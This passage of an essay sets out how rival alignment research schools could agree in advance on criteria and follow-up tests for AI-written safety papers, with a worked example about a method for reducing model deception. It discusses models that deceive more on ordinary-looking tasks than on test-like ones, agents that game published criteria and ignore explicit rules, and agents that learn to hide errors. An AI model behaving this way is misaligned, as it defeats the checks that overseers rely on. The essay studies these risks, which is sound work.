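Suppose they had instead insisted on keeping their 6 after either kind of failure. The average would then be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2, which is higher than their current mark of 6. This would show that they planned to count successes and ignore failures. The interpretability researchers' chances of 30%, 50% and 20% also fit their starting mark, as do the theorists' chances of 50%, 30% and 20%.

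### Two ways it could turn out

Suppose an AI system writes such a paper, and the neutral team runs the follow-up. On the test-like tasks, the copy without the method lies 40% of the time and the copy with it 8%, so the method removed 80% of the deception. On the ordinary-looking tasks, the figures are 30% and 27%, so it removed only 10%. With 400 tasks per copy, the true drop on the ordinary-looking tasks could plausibly be as large as about nine percentage points, but not the 15 needed to pass.

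The marks fall to 4, 2 and 1. The other copy did the same ordinary-looking tasks after the same further training, and the experimenters had agreed that the improvement should survive both. This weakens any argument that the tasks were harder or that the training removed the effect. The experimenters can still revise the method, which then starts again at 6 and is tested on new tasks.

The agreement also protects the experimenters from exaggerated criticism. The failure counts against only one claim about one method, so critics can't cite it as proof that training against benchmarks never works. Interpretability researchers had suspected this result, but it isn't evidence that their tools work, because the team didn't use them.

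Now suppose the method passes on both sets. Deception falls from 40% to 12% on the test-like tasks and from 30% to 12% on the others. The experimenters and the interpretability researchers, who started two points apart, both give the paper an 8. The theorists raise their mark to 3, which leaves them five points below both other schools, although everyone has kept their word and accepts the result.

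The schools still disagree about whether such results reveal much about a system clever enough to predict every check. For this question they use the theoretical template, with an experimenter as advocate and a theorist as critic. They also agreed in advance how the outcome would change their marks. If the critic concedes that the main objection fails, the theorists will raise their mark to 6. If the advocate concedes that the objection has no answer, the experimenters will lower theirs to 5.

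A company that wanted a single score might average 8, 8 and 3 to get 6.3. The average would hide the most useful information, which is that all three schools think the method works on current models but one doubts that this matters much for future ones.

### Would the schools risk anything that matters?

In the example, the experimenters' mark could be anywhere from 2 to 8 after the follow-up experiment, but the theorists' could only be from 1 to 3. A school could protect its reputation by accepting only tests that would barely affect its views. Members of Intrepid warned that joint projects in consciousness research can end up testing peripheral predictions. Rosenberg and colleagues found a related problem in the dispute over AI risk, where the most informative questions for one camp were seldom the most informative for the other.

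The best reply is that the table shows readers how much each school's rating depends on the result. If the theorists' rating barely changes whatever the experiment finds, nobody should treat a success as evidence that they have been won over. Organisers could also ask each school which result on current models would count most against its views, and then run one test for each school. A school that can't name any such result admits that its ratings don't depend on experiments. Some theoretical ideas do become testable later. Carlsmith points out that researchers can now run experiments on deceptive models and scalable oversight, which they could once only discuss.

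None of this makes the theorists' core claims testable now. A joint agreement could therefore help settle disputes between people who study current models, but for the theorists it would mostly just record their objections.

### Would agents learn to beat the criteria?

In earlier trials, agents found loopholes that the test designers had not foreseen. If the schools published their agreement, agents would know what to expect in the follow-up. If developers also used the schools' marks as a training reward, they would get research with the flaws that all the schools overlook.

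The schools can publish their rules, write new tasks each time, and hide those tasks from the agents, as Chen and colleagues hid their test questions. Chen and colleagues also found that a method optimised against only one benchmark did not generalise, which is a reason to use several different tests. Carlsmith adds that using a check to validate finished work is very different from training a model on that check, because training rewards the model for getting around it.

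Even a secret test fails if agents can try often enough. Suppose a worthless method has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If agents submit 50 such methods, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

Requiring each method to pass a second time on new tasks cuts this to 12%, and a limit on submissions would cut it further. These precautions could work for occasional audits, but not for a reward that a developer calculates thousands of times during training, and the schools probably couldn't stop a developer from using their published criteria that way.

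### Could a joint project keep up?

Cogitate took seven years, whereas each group of agents in Chen and colleagues' main experiments had at most 48 hours to work on a failure. By the time rival schools agreed on a test, developers might have replaced the model it was meant for.

But much of Cogitate's delay came from laboratory closures, scans of hundreds of people and a long peer review. Carlsmith notes that researchers can experiment on AI models at computer speed and examine their internals, which biologists can't do as easily with their subjects. Each training run by Chen and colleagues took about half an hour on a single chip. The forecasters' project on AI risk took only eight weeks of discussion. If an agreement covers a whole type of claim, the schools also don't have to negotiate again for every paper.

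AI could speed up the negotiation too. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models in a dispute about how people judge crowds. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the two camps disagreed about whether they do so more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. The language models extracted and organised the rival claims and drafted experiments. The researchers refined these into two preregistered studies, which found that the overestimate was greater in that case. Afterwards, the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together. The researchers did not compare this project with one run without AI, so we don't know how much time the models saved.

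Some follow-ups will still be slow. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. Review would also take time. One reviewer spending a working day on each of the 1,601 methods in that study would need more than six years. The schools would have to pick papers at random, so they could estimate how often AI-written claims hold up but would not know whether a particular unexamined paper is right.

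Agents could run some of the follow-ups, but someone would have to check that they kept to the agreement. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay by members of Kirgis's team, their agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for an AI review and how long the paper could be.

### Who would run the test?

Few people understand alignment research well without belonging to one of its schools, and many alignment researchers work for the companies whose models they would be testing. This is less of a problem for an experiment like the one in the example, because the schools make most of the difficult judgements beforehand, when they write the table. The team that runs the follow-up needs to be good at training and testing models, so engineers from other areas of machine learning could do it.

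A theoretical dispute needs a referee who can follow the argument. The referee can be an insider if both sides trust them, and Kahneman and Hertwig chose Mellers on that basis. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make a collaboration seem fairer to participants. If an AI system wrote the paper, though, an AI referee with the same training may miss the same mistakes, and the company that built the referee may have an interest in the verdict. Using models from several companies would reduce both problems, although the models all learn from much of the same text.

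### Rivals can share a mistake

All the schools could agree and still be wrong. The joint statement on AI progress predicted that AI systems would probably be unable to discover new science on their own in early 2029. Before the end of 2026, AI systems had solved open problems in mathematics. Arguably, a proof isn't a scientific discovery, but the shared prediction already looks too cautious.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss methods that make experts confront one another's views, such as adversarial review and the Delphi method, in which a panel revises its estimates over several rounds. They think these methods could improve the judgements that developers train agents on, but probably not enough, because all human judgement is limited.

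A defender of joint criteria can answer that researchers from different schools are less likely to overlook the same thing. How much this helps depends on how far their blind spots overlap. Suppose that each of three schools misses 30% of the serious flaws in AI-written papers. If they miss them independently, all three will miss only 0.3³ = 2.7%. But suppose that 20% of flaws are invisible to everyone, and that each school independently misses an eighth of the others. Each still misses 30% in total, but now the share that all three miss is

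0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 20.2%.

In that case, two extra schools reduce the missed flaws by only a third.

An experiment could show which case is closer to the truth. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team use an agent to look for them. Carlsmith suggests something similar for philosophical arguments. Organisers could give the same papers to panels from a single school and to mixed panels of the same size, and count the errors each panel finds. If the mixed panels found no more, rival schools would have much less reason to work out an agreement. Nobody appears to have made this comparison. It would need realistic errors, and the most dangerous ones are hard to imitate because agents learn to make them when people reward work that looks right.
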